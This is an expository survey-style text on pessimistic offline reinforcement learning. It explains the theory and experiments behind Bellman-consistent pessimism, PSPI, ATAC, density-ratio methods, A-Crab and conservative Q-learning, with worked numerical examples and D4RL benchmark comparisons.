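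The full theorem also covers comparators that the data cover only in part. Suppose γ is 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the comparator spends 1% of its discounted time on state-action pairs missing from the data. The proof applies the usual bound to the other 99% and adds at most 1.9 to the loss for the missing pairs, out of a largest possible return of 10. It adds less if the functions in the version space have roughly the same values on those pairs. Some earlier methods ignore pairs that are rarer than a chosen cutoff, which is hard to tune without testing policies. Here the split between covered and missing pairs appears only in the proof, so the guarantee holds for whichever split gives the smallest bound.

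### What makes the lower bound valid, and what makes it tight

Jiang and Xie separate the roles of the two assumptions. Realizability makes the lower bound valid. The true Q-function of π equals its own expected target, so another function g can predict those targets better only by chance. The true Q-function's corrected loss is therefore close to zero, which keeps it in the version space, so the minimum over that space cannot exceed the true return.

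Completeness makes the bound tight. Without it, even the best g may predict the targets poorly, so the correction subtracts too much and functions with large Bellman errors can pass the test. The proof uses tightness only for the comparator, so the theorem requires realizability for every candidate policy but completeness only for the comparator's Bellman operator.

The two-state example that made bootstrapping diverge shows the difference. In that example, the class gives A the value w and B the value 2w. With unlimited data split evenly between the states, the corrected loss is 2.5(1 − 1.2γ)²w². The correct answer, w = 0, always has zero loss, so the lower bound is valid for any γ. When γ is 0.99, every other w has a positive loss and enough data will exclude it, even though bootstrapping diverges. But when γ is 5/6, every w has zero loss, so no amount of data can exclude any of them, and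 the lower bound is the lowest value in the class.

### Comparison with PEVI

For linear functions, PEVI's theory covers only linear MDPs, whereas Xie and colleagues assume only realizability and Bellman completeness. Their method also doesn't require a confidence interval at each state and action, so their theorem applies to any kind of function class.

Bellman-consistent pessimism also gives a better rate in linear problems. Its bound contains a factor of √d, where d is the number of features, while PEVI's contains a factor of d. With 50 features, it therefore needs about one-fiftieth as much data for the same accuracy. This comparison assumes a small, finite number of actions. The original proof missed a factor equal to the number of actions. The corrected version avoids that factor by using softmax policies, which give higher-scoring actions a higher probability instead of always taking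 the best one. Splitting the data between steps, as described earlier, can also remove the extra √d from PEVI's bound.

PEVI is much easier to compute because it makes one backward pass of regressions, whereas the version-space method has to search through every candidate policy and solve a constrained minimization for each. Xie and colleagues therefore call their first algorithm information-theoretic, meaning that it shows how much data is enough but is not meant to be run.

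### A version that can be run: PSPI

The second algorithm, pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI), replaces the search with repeated updates of a single policy. It alternates between a critic, a value function that evaluates the current policy, and an actor, the policy itself.

1. Start with a policy π₁ that chooses actions uniformly at random.
2. In round k, let the critic fₖ be the function in F that minimizes f(s₀, πₖ) + λE(f, πₖ). This favors a low initial value but penalizes inconsistency with the data.
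3. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(η fₖ(s, a)) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. This gives πₖ₊₁.
4. After K rounds, return a mixture of the policies. At the start of each run, it picks one of π₁, …, π_K at random and follows it to the end.

PSPI is oracle-efficient, meaning that it is fast if a subroutine can solve step 2. For linear functions, step 2 is a convex quadratic problem, which standard software solves quickly. Step 3 needs no table of all states, because the algorithm can compute the policy's probabilities from the stored critics as needed.

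For each round, J(c) − J(πₖ) equals 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of three averages. Here T fₖ is the expected Bellman target of fₖ under πₖ.

| Quantity | Averaged over the visits of | What controls it |
|---|---|---|
| fₖ(s, c) − fₖ(s, πₖ) | the comparator | the exponential-weights update |
| T fₖ − fₖ | the comparator | single-policy coverage |
| fₖ − T fₖ | the current policy πₖ | pessimism |

The average Bellman error over the current policy's visits would normally be the hardest to control, because πₖ may go where there are no data. But by the identity used earlier, this average is proportional to the critic's estimate of πₖ's return minus the true return. A pessimistic critic makes this difference at most zero, so the data need not cover πₖ. A small positive error can remain because step 2 uses a penalty instead of a strict limit. The Bellman error over the comparator's visits is small because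 it is small on the data and the data cover the comparator.

This leaves the comparator's advantage over πₖ according to the critic. If πₖ were greedy with respect to fₖ, this advantage could not be positive, but πₖ must be chosen before fₖ can be computed. Using the previous critic instead also fails. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the current policy always takes A. The worst critic then puts A near 0 and B near 10. A greedy actor switches to B, and the next critic reverses the two values. The actor's choice is worth about 0 under each round's critic, while always taking A would average about 5 across rounds. Exponential weights change the policy only a little each round, so it stays near an even mixture, which is worth at least 4.9 under every consistent critic.

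More generally, this kind of update guarantees that the average advantage over K rounds is at most 2V√(2 log|A|/K), where |A| is the number of actions, even if an adversary chooses the critics. With four actions and γ = 0.99, it takes about 11 million rounds to reduce this part of the loss bound to a tenth of V.

PSPI also has weaker statistical guarantees than the full search. The bound for the full search shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. Halving the bound for PSPI takes eight times as much data with linear functions, where the rate is n^(−1/3), and 32 times as much with general classes, where it is n^(−1/5). The general rate is slow because the set of policies that PSPI might produce grows with the number of rounds, although Xie and colleagues consider their estimate of its size conservative. Completeness must also hold for all of those policies, since nobody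 knows in advance which ones PSPI will produce.

### Why the critic is hard to train with neural networks

Xie and colleagues did not test PSPI on benchmarks. With neural networks, the main difficulty is the correction for double sampling. It subtracts a minimum over g, so the critic has to minimize over f while maximizing over g. Jiang and Xie cite some successes in training two networks against each other this way but warn that it can be difficult to tune. By contrast, practitioners have spent years refining ordinary bootstrapped updates.

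The guarantee no longer holds if bootstrapped updates replace the critic's objective. In a task with a fixed number of steps, bootstrapping fits the last step's values first, then holds them fixed while it fits earlier steps. Pessimism about the initial state can then do little to change the values of later states, whereas the version-space method chooses the whole function at once.

The actor is also difficult to implement. PSPI has to store every past critic, and rescaling the probabilities requires a sum over all actions, which is impractical when there are very many. A separate policy network avoids both problems, but it has to trade off errors in some states against errors in others. The theory would weight each state by how often the comparator visits it, which is unknown. Jiang and Xie describe finding an efficient method with guarantees for separate policy classes as an open problem.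 Adversarially trained actor-critic, the deep algorithm derived from PSPI, makes some of these compromises.

### Realizability and coverage are not enough

Completeness is the assumption most worth removing, because enlarging the function class can break it. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability and good coverage would not be enough on their own. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021). In some problems, no algorithm can learn a good policy from a reasonable amount of data, even though the class contains the true value functions and the coverage coefficient is bounded. Even with linear functions and a fixed number of features, offline learning can require arbitrarily more data than online learning.

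They attribute the difficulty to what they call over-coverage, where the dataset includes states that policies rarely or never reach from the initial state. A coverage coefficient does not detect this, because it measures only whether the data miss something the policy visits. Whole trajectories from a behavior policy cannot contain unreachable states, which may be part of why they help, as in the positive result Che describes.

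The theorem means that any general guarantee needs some further assumption about the function class, the data or the environment. Pessimism can still be useful without completeness, since a lower bound can remain valid.

### Replacing completeness with density ratios

One alternative is to model how the comparator's visits differ from the data. Let w(s, a) be the density ratio d(s, a)/μ(s, a), whose largest value is the plain coverage coefficient. Instead of squaring the Bellman error, these methods compute

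| average of w(s, a) ( f(s, a) − r − γ f(s′, π) ) |

and take the largest result over a class W of possible ratios. Without the square, the noise in the next state averages out, so there is no double-sampling problem. The true Q-function scores zero for every w, apart from sampling error. If W contains the correct ratio for π, a small score also guarantees that f gives nearly the right return.

The weights are necessary because errors that are not squared can cancel. In the example with S, X and Y, the wrong function is 2.5 too high at X and 2.5 too low at Y, and its unweighted average error is zero. This cancellation is harmless for runs that start in S, where the function's value of 5 is correct. It would matter for a policy that reached X more often than Y, and a ratio that gives more weight to X would reveal the error.

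A version space based on this loss also gives a pessimistic algorithm. Its lower bound is valid if the Q-functions of all candidate policies are realizable, and tight if the comparator's density ratio is realizable. The density-ratio assumption therefore replaces completeness.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan et al., 2022) reduces the requirements further. Concentrability is another name for coverage. The method expresses the search for the best policy as a linear program and solves directly for the optimal policy's value function and density ratio, so only those two functions have to be in their classes, instead of a Q-function for every candidate policy. However, its rate is much slower. It adds strong regularization to rule out degenerate solutions, and the number of samples needed for a loss of ε grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the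 loss takes 64 times as much data. Faster rates usually require additional assumptions, and a method that represents the ratios with neural networks again has to train two networks against each other.

### When only the final result is recorded

All of these methods assume a reward for every step, but many datasets record only a final result, such as whether a patient recovered or a proof was accepted. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, adapt the approach behind PSPI to this setting. The critic in their algorithm, OPAC, chooses a value function and a reward function together. The value function must satisfy the Bellman equation for those rewards, and the rewards along each recorded run must add up to roughly its recorded score.

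For tasks with H steps and a total score between 0 and H, OPAC's loss with n runs is at most of order H²√(C/n), up to logarithms. This bound assumes completeness for every reward function the critic might choose. No algorithm can improve on the dependence on H and n, because even with deterministic transitions and good coverage, a loss of at most ε can require on the order of H⁴/ε² runs. Ren and Xie obtain the same dependence on H, C and n when the data show only which of two runs a person preferred, provided the preferences follow a standard statistical model.

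The result depends on the objective being a sum of rewards. If a run counts as a success only when every step succeeds, the number of runs required can grow as 2^H for a task with H steps, or about a million runs for 20 steps, again with deterministic transitions and good coverage. Ren and Xie identify conditions under which other objectives remain learnable. These conditions require the final result to preserve enough information about the individual steps.

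## Adversarially trained actor-critic: the same idea with neural networks

PSPI was published without experiments, and its guarantee holds only if λ, the weight on the Bellman error, is well chosen. A year later, several of the same researchers addressed both problems with ATAC, introduced in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022). ATAC uses a lower bound on a policy's improvement over the behavior policy, rather than on the policy's total return. The paper calls this relative pessimism, and PSPI's approach absolute pessimism.

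The change matters because such a weight is hard to set without testing policies. For example, if every setting gives a policy at least as good as current practice, a hospital can start with the most cautious setting and relax it gradually while watching the results.

### The game between actor and critic

As in PSPI, the actor is a policy π and the critic is a value function f. Let

G(f, π) = average over the data of f(s, π) − f(s, a),

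where a is the recorded action. G measures how much higher f rates the policy's actions than the recorded ones. The actor and the critic have different objectives:

- For a given π, the critic is the function f_π in F that minimizes G(f, π) + βE(f, π).
- The actor is the policy in Π that maximizes G(f_π, π).

Here E(f, π) is the mean squared Bellman error on the data, and β is a nonnegative weight. The critic is the value function that makes the actor look worst compared with the behavior policy, subject to a penalty for contradicting the data. The larger β is, the less pessimistic the critic can be. The actor and critic are playing what economists call a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the actor) moves first and a follower (the critic) responds.

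Write μ for the behavior policy. With unlimited data, a standard identity gives

J(π) − J(μ) = G(Q^π, π)/(1 − γ),

where Q^π is the true Q-function of π. If Q^π rates the policy's actions 0.02 higher on average than the recorded ones and γ is 0.99, the policy's return is higher by 2. The average is over states in the data, so nobody needs to know which states π would visit.

If the true values were known, subtracting J(μ) would not change which policy is best, because J(μ) is the same for every policy π. Jiang and Xie point out that the subtraction does matter under pessimism. The critic's function then determines the estimated values of both π and μ, so it cannot give π a lower estimated value than μ where the two act alike.

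### Why the learned policy is no worse than the behavior policy

The proof assumes unlimited data, a function class that contains the Q-function of every candidate policy, and a policy class that contains μ. For any β ≥ 0 and any candidate π,

(1 − γ)(J(π) − J(μ)) = G(Q^π, π) = G(Q^π, π) + βE(Q^π, π) ≥ G(f_π, π) + βE(f_π, π) ≥ G(f_π, π).

The first step is the identity above. The second holds because Q^π has no Bellman error, the third because f_π minimizes the critic's objective, and the last because a squared error cannot be negative. The actor therefore maximizes a lower bound on its true gain.

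G(f, μ) is zero for every f, because the behavior policy μ takes the recorded actions. The highest lower bound is therefore at least zero, so the learned policy's true gain is too. The argument doesn't require Bellman completeness, and the data only has to cover μ.

A two-armed bandit shows the difference from absolute pessimism. The good arm always gives a reward of 1 and the bad arm always gives 0. The behavior policy chooses each arm with equal probability, so its average reward is 0.5. Let F contain every pair of values between 0 and 1. Solving both games exactly gives these probabilities of choosing the good arm, which are also the expected returns.

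| β | Relative pessimism | Absolute pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | any probability |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 or more | 1 | 1 |

With β = 0.5, absolute pessimism does worse than the coin toss, even though the data show each arm's exact reward. If the actor chooses the good arm with probability p, the absolute critic lowers that arm's value by p/β, so choosing the good arm more often makes it look worse. The relative critic lowers the good arm's value and raises the bad arm's, each by (p − 0.5)/β, so it is pessimistic only when the actor departs from the coin toss.

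When β is zero, the critic does not use the rewards or transitions. Any departure from the recorded behavior then gets a negative score if some function in F assigns it a lower value than the recorded behavior, so the best the actor can do is imitate. Cheng and colleagues compare this case to imitation methods that train one network to detect differences between the learner and the demonstrator, and they describe imitation as the most pessimistic form of offline reinforcement learning, since without rewards there is always a scenario in which departing from the demonstrator is a mistake.

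The imitating policy can choose different actions from those in the data if every function in F gives both choices the same average value. In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, the data contained only C, and every function gave C the average of A's and B's values, so taking A and B equally often also scores zero. This is harmless if F contains the true values, because the mixture is then worth exactly as much as C.

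### Guarantees with limited data

The theoretical version of ATAC alternates between critic and actor updates for K rounds, like PSPI, and returns a mixture of all the policies. The critic's objective uses the same corrected Bellman loss. The actor can use any no-regret update rule, meaning that its average shortfall against any fixed policy, as measured by each round's critic, goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. PSPI's exponential-weights update is one such rule.

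Let c be a comparator policy, n the number of transitions and d the logarithm of the number of functions and policies divided by the failure probability. Under realizability and Bellman completeness, with high probability,

J(c) − J(π̂) ≤ optimization error + constant × V√C · (d/n)^(1/3)/(1 − γ),

provided β grows in proportion to n^(2/3). Here C is the refined coverage coefficient based on Bellman errors.

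The cube root comes from using a penalty instead of a strict limit on the Bellman error. With a penalty, the critic's estimate can become more pessimistic at the expense of a mean squared Bellman error of order 1/β, which adds an error of order 1/√β to the bound. A larger β reduces this error but amplifies the sampling noise in the Bellman loss, which adds an error of order β/n. With a million transitions, a β of about 10,000 makes both errors roughly 0.01, ignoring constants.

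Halving this bound takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for the version-space search and 32 times for PSPI with general function classes. The PSPI figure is not directly comparable, because its analysis allows for a policy class that grows with every round. Cheng and colleagues say that ATAC would have the same guarantee as PSPI with that class. A strict limit on the Bellman error would give ATAC the same rate as the version-space search, but they consider it impractical to implement.

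The finite-data guarantee against the behavior policy is stronger:

J(μ) − J(π̂) ≤ optimization error + constant × ( V√(d/n) + βV²d/n )/(1 − γ).

The guarantee that the learned policy is no worse than the behavior policy μ, which Cheng and colleagues call robust policy improvement, does not require completeness and holds however inaccurate the critic is. In the general proof, the loss includes the critic's average Bellman error over the data minus its average over the state-action pairs the comparator visits. When the comparator is the behavior policy, the two averages are equal and cancel. The bound goes to zero as the dataset size n grows, as long as β grows more slowly than n. With a fixed dataset, a very large β can still produce a policy worse than μ, so the guarantee holds for every β only with unlimited data.

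### The neural-network version

The practical version of ATAC uses two critic networks and one policy network, each with three layers. It also keeps a slowly changing copy of each critic, called a target network, to compute stable targets. Each training step does the following:

1. Sample 256 transitions from the dataset.
2. Move both critics one gradient step toward a lower G + βE, then shrink the weights of any layer whose norm exceeds 100.
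3. Move the policy one gradient step toward a higher G, as measured by the first critic only.
4. Move each target network 0.5% of the way toward its critic.

The critics' learning rate is 0.0005 and the policy's is 1,000 times smaller, so the critics can adapt to each policy before it changes much. ATAC uses this two-timescale scheme instead of solving the critic's problem exactly. Cheng and colleagues chose the rates without testing any policy in the environment. When β is zero, ATAC does imitation learning, so they picked the rates that gave the lowest imitation error on two Hopper datasets.

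For the Bellman error, the code uses what they call the double-Q residual algorithm loss:

(1 − w) × average of ( f(s, a) − r − γ f(s′, π) )² + w × average of ( f(s, a) − r − γ f̄(s′, π) )²,

where f̄ is the lower of the two target networks' values and w is 0.5. The second term is ordinary bootstrapping, in which the target stays fixed during the gradient step. In the first term, the same network appears on both sides and the gradient changes both. This residual term is a fixed objective, so training on it is stable, but it can converge extremely slowly.

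Cheng and colleagues tried different values of w on three Hopper datasets. Training was unstable with bootstrapping alone (w = 1), and the Bellman error diverged on the medium-replay data. Using only the residual term (w = 0) kept training stable but produced poor policies. Values in between usually did much better on both stability and policy quality, and 0.5 did best on all three datasets.

They also found that the limit on the critics' weights was crucial for stable training across all values of β, and that the usual alternative, a penalty on large weights, was less reliable. A lower limit on the policy's randomness keeps the policy from settling too early on a poor solution. Updating the policy with only one critic matters when β is small. When they used the lower of the two critics' values instead, as SAC does, the policy's objective oscillated between the critics.

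Each run started with 100 epochs of copying the recorded actions, followed by 900 epochs (1.8 million training steps) of ATAC. β was the only setting that varied between datasets. Its value was chosen from zero and the powers of 4 between 1/256 and 256 by testing the resulting policies in the simulator.

### Results on D4RL

The main experiments covered 12 datasets from simulated walking and running robots and 12 from a simulated robot hand. Cheng and colleagues ran ATAC with ten random seeds and reported the median score. For the competing methods, they copied scores from the original papers. Of these, CQL lowers the estimated values of unseen actions, COMBO adds a learned model of the environment, and TD3+BC and IQL keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Cheng and colleagues also ran the first empirical test of PSPI, using an absolute version of ATAC whose critic lowers the policy's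 value in the initial state.

The table shows some of these 2022 scores. "Expert" in a dataset's name means expert runs make up all or part of the data, and "replay" means the data come from an agent's training history.

| Dataset | Behavior policy | ATAC | Absolute version | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | −0.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 35.4 | – |
| Hopper, medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 | 86.6 | 66.3 |
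| Walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 32.6 | 73.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 | 62.4 | 86.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 | 111.0 | 91.5 |
| Pen, human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 | 37.5 | 71.5 |
| Pen, expert | 105.7 | 136.2 | 97.7 | 107.0 | – |

ATAC averaged 68.4 over the 12 walking and running datasets, compared with 64.1 for COMBO, 56.5 for the absolute version, 54.9 for CQL and 54.6 for TD3+BC. On the nine of these datasets with IQL results, ATAC averaged 88.0 and IQL 77.0. Relative pessimism made the most difference on mixed data that included expert runs. On most of the medium and replay datasets, the absolute version did about as well as ATAC. ATAC's worst result was on HalfCheetah's random data, which the researchers attribute to a learning rate too low for training to converge.

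ATAC's lead over CQL and TD3+BC may be due largely to the version of the D4RL datasets used. Cheng and colleagues list the same CQL and TD3+BC scores beside their ATAC results on version 0 and on version 2, so at least one of these comparisons mixes versions. Excluding the Hopper datasets, which have a bug in version 0, ATAC averaged 51.8 on the eight remaining datasets in version 0 and 62.9 on the same eight in version 2. The listed CQL and TD3+BC scores average about 50 each. ATAC's scores also depend on choosing β by testing in the simulator, which a purely offline user could not do.

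The experiments broadly support robust policy improvement. On one Hopper dataset, ATAC beat the behavior policy for values of β from about 0.01 to 10, whereas the absolute version did so only in a narrow range. These results use the best of nine policies saved during each run, so Cheng and colleagues also scored policies from throughout training, at every value of β. On Hopper's medium data, more than 90% of these policies beat the behavior policy. On Walker2d's medium-replay data, the median policy scored 4.5 times as high as the behavior policy, but nearly a third scored close to zero. On expert data for a hammering task, the median policy scored about 60% below the behavior policy. These figures include policies from unfinished training and badly chosen values of β, both of which someone tuning ATAC on a real system would encounter.

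On datasets that contain human demonstrations or imitations of them, no method in the comparison matched the behavior policy. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the assumption that Π contains μ fails here. A person's next action may depend on earlier events, while the policy network takes only the current state as input.

Later comparisons don't make clear how ATAC ranks today. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) retuned TD3+BC and IQL before comparing its own method with them, but its main tables include neither ATAC nor its absolute version. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained ATAC on D4RL data with deliberately wrong rewards. On one dataset, ATAC scored 111.1 with the true rewards and 110.9 with their signs reversed, while on another its score fell from 91.5 to 41.0. A high score therefore doesn't always mean that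 ATAC has learned much from the rewards.

### Where the code departs from the theorems

| | Theorems | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | exact solution in every round | one gradient step at a time |
| Bellman error | corrected for noise in the targets | half residual, half bootstrapped, with no correction |
| Actor | an update with no regret | Adam, a standard gradient method |
| Result | mixture of the policies from all rounds | last policy, or the best of nine saved ones |
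| β | grows as n^(2/3) | best of several values in simulator tests |

The Bellman error is the most serious difference. Its residual term is the simple estimate that favored a wrong value function in the example with states S, X and Y. Its bootstrapped term is the kind of update that Jiang and Xie say breaks PSPI's guarantee, because pessimism about the initial state has little effect on later values. This problem seems less damaging for ATAC than for its absolute version, because G applies pessimism at every state in the data. The guarantee against the behavior policy can also hold even with a bad critic, but its proof still requires the true Q-functions to have a low loss and the critic to minimize its objective, and the code ensures neither condition.

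Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Adam has no formal no-regret guarantee for neural networks. They know of a time- and memory-efficient update with such a guarantee only for linear value functions with softmax policies.

### Policies with a network of their own

Even with a perfect critic, the code would still differ from the theory because all states share the policy network's parameters. An update that helps in one state may therefore hurt in another. Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*, call this contextual coupling.

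Suppose half of the recorded decisions come from state X and half from state Y, with left and right equally common in each. Going left gives a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y, and going right gives the reverse. The policy has a single parameter, the probability of going left, which is the same in both states. If 90% of runs start in X, always going left has an average return of 0.9, and if 90% start in Y, always going right does. The data cover both of these policies, with a coefficient of 3.6. But an update that uses only the data is the same in both cases. Any policy's average returns in the two cases add up to 1, so in one of them its return is at most 0.5, which is at least 0.4 below the best policy's.

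Li, Zhang and Jiang prove this more generally. They construct two one-step problems and show that any update based only on the data distribution has a loss that never shrinks in at least one of them, even with exact critics, good coverage and unlimited data. Knowing where runs start would solve the example above, but in longer tasks nobody knows which states the comparator visits. Estimates made by reweighting the data are either very noisy or require all-policy coverage, which pessimism is meant to avoid.

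Jiang and Xie had described this problem as open, and the 2026 paper solves it under an extra assumption. Roughly, it must be possible to adjust the policy's parameters to match how the critic rates actions relative to one another. Li, Zhang and Jiang give two efficient updates with guarantees under this condition. One fits the critic's relative ratings by least squares, and the other reweights the data to guard against a mismatch between actor and critic. When the comparator generated the data, the second update is closely related to copying the recorded actions. For PSPI's original update, they also replace the number of actions in the bound with a measure of how far the comparator is from the starting policy, which extends the guarantee to continuous actions.

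The conflict between states does not affect the comparison with the behavior policy in the same way, because that comparison depends on exactly the states in the data. ATAC's safety guarantee is therefore better supported than its guarantee against the best covered policy.

### A-Crab: averaging the Bellman error before penalizing it

*Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao, 2023) introduces A-Crab, which improves ATAC's rate by changing one term. It replaces the squared Bellman error with the density-ratio loss described earlier, which is the largest weighted average of the Bellman error over a class W of possible weights.

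The loss against a comparator depends on the critic's average Bellman error over the data and over the comparator's visits. A weight of 1 everywhere gives the first average, and the comparator's density ratio gives the second. If W contains both weights, the two errors together are at most twice the new penalty, so β = 2 is enough for any amount of data. ATAC's β has to grow with the data because its squared error controls these averages only indirectly.

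The bound on A-Crab's loss shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data instead of eight. Like other methods based on density ratios, A-Crab does not need Bellman completeness. It keeps the guarantee against the behavior policy as long as β grows more slowly than √n.

Its coverage coefficient is the root mean square of the density ratio over the data, instead of the maximum. Suppose the comparator takes an arm 1% of the time and that arm makes up 0.01% of the data. The largest ratio is 100, but the root mean square is about 1.4, because the comparator rarely takes that arm and it is also rare in the data.

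Zhu and colleagues also prove that ATAC's slower rate cannot be improved in the worst case. In their example, a safe arm has a slightly higher expected reward than a coin-flip arm, and F contains one function that is right about the coin-flip arm and one that overrates it. With a million samples and β = 10,000, the expected rewards are 0.51 for the safe arm and 0.5 for the other. If the coin-flip arm's average reward in the data is high enough, the large β makes the critic fit this noise, and ATAC chooses the wrong arm. The loss is 0.01, ten times 1/√n. But this error requires an average more than about three standard errors above 0.5, which happens in roughly one in 700 datasets, so the example does not show that ATAC usually learns this slowly.

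The practical version of A-Crab loses part of the theoretical advantage. To avoid training a third kind of network, it allows any weights between zero and a constant. When each state appears only once in the data, such weights can pick out individual errors, so the noise in the next state no longer averages out. Zhu and colleagues also found that adding ATAC's squared error back improved the results.

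The A-Crab paper compares this version with ATAC on the 12 walking and running datasets, using eight random seeds. A-Crab reached higher and steadier returns on several of them, including Walker2d's random data and Hopper's medium-expert data, and varied less between seeds in most cases. But the paper tunes the weight limit separately for each dataset, choosing from eight candidates, and keeps ATAC's β unchanged. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tuning this extra setting.

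## Conservative Q-learning: pushing down the values of unseen actions

ATAC's critic lowers the values it assigns to the policy's actions relative to those of the recorded actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) had used this penalty two years earlier. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (June 2020), about six months before PEVI, so the deep methods did not simply follow the theory. The paper's proofs built on earlier theory about safe policy improvement, and theorists later studied when CQL succeeds. CQL adds about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm, and it became one of the most widely used baselines in the field.

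### The penalty in a table

In each round, CQL computes the Bellman targets y(s, a) for the current policy π, holds them fixed, and chooses the Q-function that minimizes

α × average over the data of ( Q(s, π) − Q(s, a) ) + ½ × average over the data of ( Q(s, a) − y(s, a) )².

Here a is the recorded action, and α sets the strength of the penalty. ATAC's critic has the same two terms, with its β equal to 1/(2α). But ATAC's theoretical critic optimizes its values and their targets together, while CQL computes the targets from the previous round's values.

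Suppose the Q-function is a table and every action appears in every recorded state. Let π_β(a|s) be the share of action a among the decisions recorded in state s. For one state, the part of the objective that involves Q(s, a) is

α ( π(a|s) − π_β(a|s) ) Q(s, a) + ½ π_β(a|s) ( Q(s, a) − y(s, a) )².

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by π_β(a|s) gives

Q(s, a) = y(s, a) − α ( π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1 ).

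CQL therefore lowers the value of actions that the policy takes more often than the data do, and raises the value of the others. Averaged over the policy's own actions, the penalty is

α Σ π (π/π_β − 1) = α Σ (π − π_β)²/π_β,

with the sums over actions. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies the second sum as the Pearson chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which also serves as a penalty in some language-model training. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy matches the data exactly.

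For example, suppose 90% of the actions in the data are A and 10% are B, while the policy chooses A 10% of the time and B 90%.

| Action | Share in the data | Policy's probability | Change in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.89α |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | −8α |

The policy's average value falls by about 7.1α, which is α times the divergence. The behavior policy's average value does not change, because a rise of 0.9 × 0.89α cancels a fall of 0.1 × 8α. Bootstrapping adds up the penalties from later steps, so if the divergence were 7.1 in every state and γ were 0.99, the policy's value would fall by about 710α.

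For a policy that always takes one action, the divergence is 1/π_β − 1, which in a bandit is the coverage coefficient minus 1. In the bandit with 101 arms, CQL would lower the good arm's estimated value by 0.01α and each poor arm's by 10,099α.

### What the lower bounds cover

Kumar and colleagues first analyze a simpler penalty that omits the term raising the values of recorded actions. It lowers each Q-value by απ/π_β. If α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error everywhere, then with high probability no Q-value in any recorded state exceeds its true value. But this penalty also lowers the value of the behavior policy by α at every step, which adds up to 100α when γ is 0.99.

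The full penalty avoids this, at the cost of a weaker kind of bound. Individual Q-values can now be too high, as A's is in the example. The theorem covers only the policy's average value in each recorded state, which with high probability is no higher than the truth if

α > K × (largest 1/√n(s)) × (largest 1/divergence at s).

Here n(s) is the number of times state s appears, and K depends on the noise, the largest reward and the discount factor. Quadrupling the data halves the α this condition requires. With no sampling error, any positive α is enough.

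If the policy matches the data in even one state, the divergence there is zero and no finite α satisfies the condition. CQL subtracts nothing in such a state, so sampling error can still make it overestimate the behavior policy's value. This error is usually much smaller than the errors on unfamiliar actions.

Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL overrates some policy unless the term that raises values uses the distribution of the recorded actions. If that term raised A and B equally in the example, CQL would overrate by 0.44α a policy that chose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3.

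Another theorem allows for a policy that lags behind the Q-values during training. The lower bound still holds if the lag is small compared with the divergence. If the latest Q-values imply probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for A and B, the divergence is 0.11, and the actual policy's probabilities can differ from these by at most about 0.06. Because of this result, the practical version gives the policy a learning rate of 0.00003, a tenth of the Q-function's.

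Kumar and colleagues show that the policy with the highest value under the complete CQL algorithm maximizes return in the environment estimated from the data, minus a penalty of α/(1 − γ) times the policy's average divergence from the behavior policy. With high probability, this policy's true return is at least the behavior policy's, plus the improvement estimated from the data, minus an allowance for sampling error. The main part of this allowance grows as 1/(1 − γ)², so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it about 100 times larger. The guarantee compares CQL only with the behavior policy, so it doesn't show that CQL finds the best policy the data cover.

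### Unseen actions and function approximation

These results all assume that every action appears in every recorded state. If an action never appears in a state, the squared Bellman error does not involve its value there, and in a table the penalty alone would push that value to minus infinity. In robot tasks with continuous actions, this applies to almost every action. In practice, the values stay finite because a network shares its parameters between actions and training stops after a limited number of steps.

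Kumar and colleagues extend the lower bound to linear functions, where it holds for the policy's value averaged over the recorded states rather than in each state. Here α must also be large enough to offset any overestimation that arises because the function class cannot represent the targets. If the class can represent them, any positive α is enough under the theorem.

That last claim needs a further condition. Suppose there is one state with two equally common actions, whose rewards are 2 and 1, and the function class assigns them the values 2w and w, which are correct at w = 1. For a policy that always takes the second action, the penalty is α(w − 1.5w) = −0.5αw, which falls as w grows. The objective is lowest at w = 1 + 0.2α, so CQL overestimates this policy's value for every positive α. The problem disappears if the class can also add a constant to all the values.

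The extension to neural networks relies on the same argument and covers only a single gradient step on a network that behaves almost like a linear function. Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

### How the penalty differs from a confidence interval

CQL's penalty depends on an action's share of the data in a state, not on the number of samples. Unlike PEVI's confidence width, it therefore doesn't shrink when every action gets proportionally more data, unless someone lowers α. If every arm in the 101-arm bandit had 100 times as many samples, the confidence penalty for a poor arm would fall from 2.04 to 0.20, but CQL's penalty would still be 10,099α.

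CQL can therefore penalize an action whose value is already well known. If B has 10,000 samples with rewards between 0 and 1, its average reward is probably within about 0.02 of the true mean. CQL with α = 1 still lowers B's estimated value by 8 in the example, because A has 90,000 samples.

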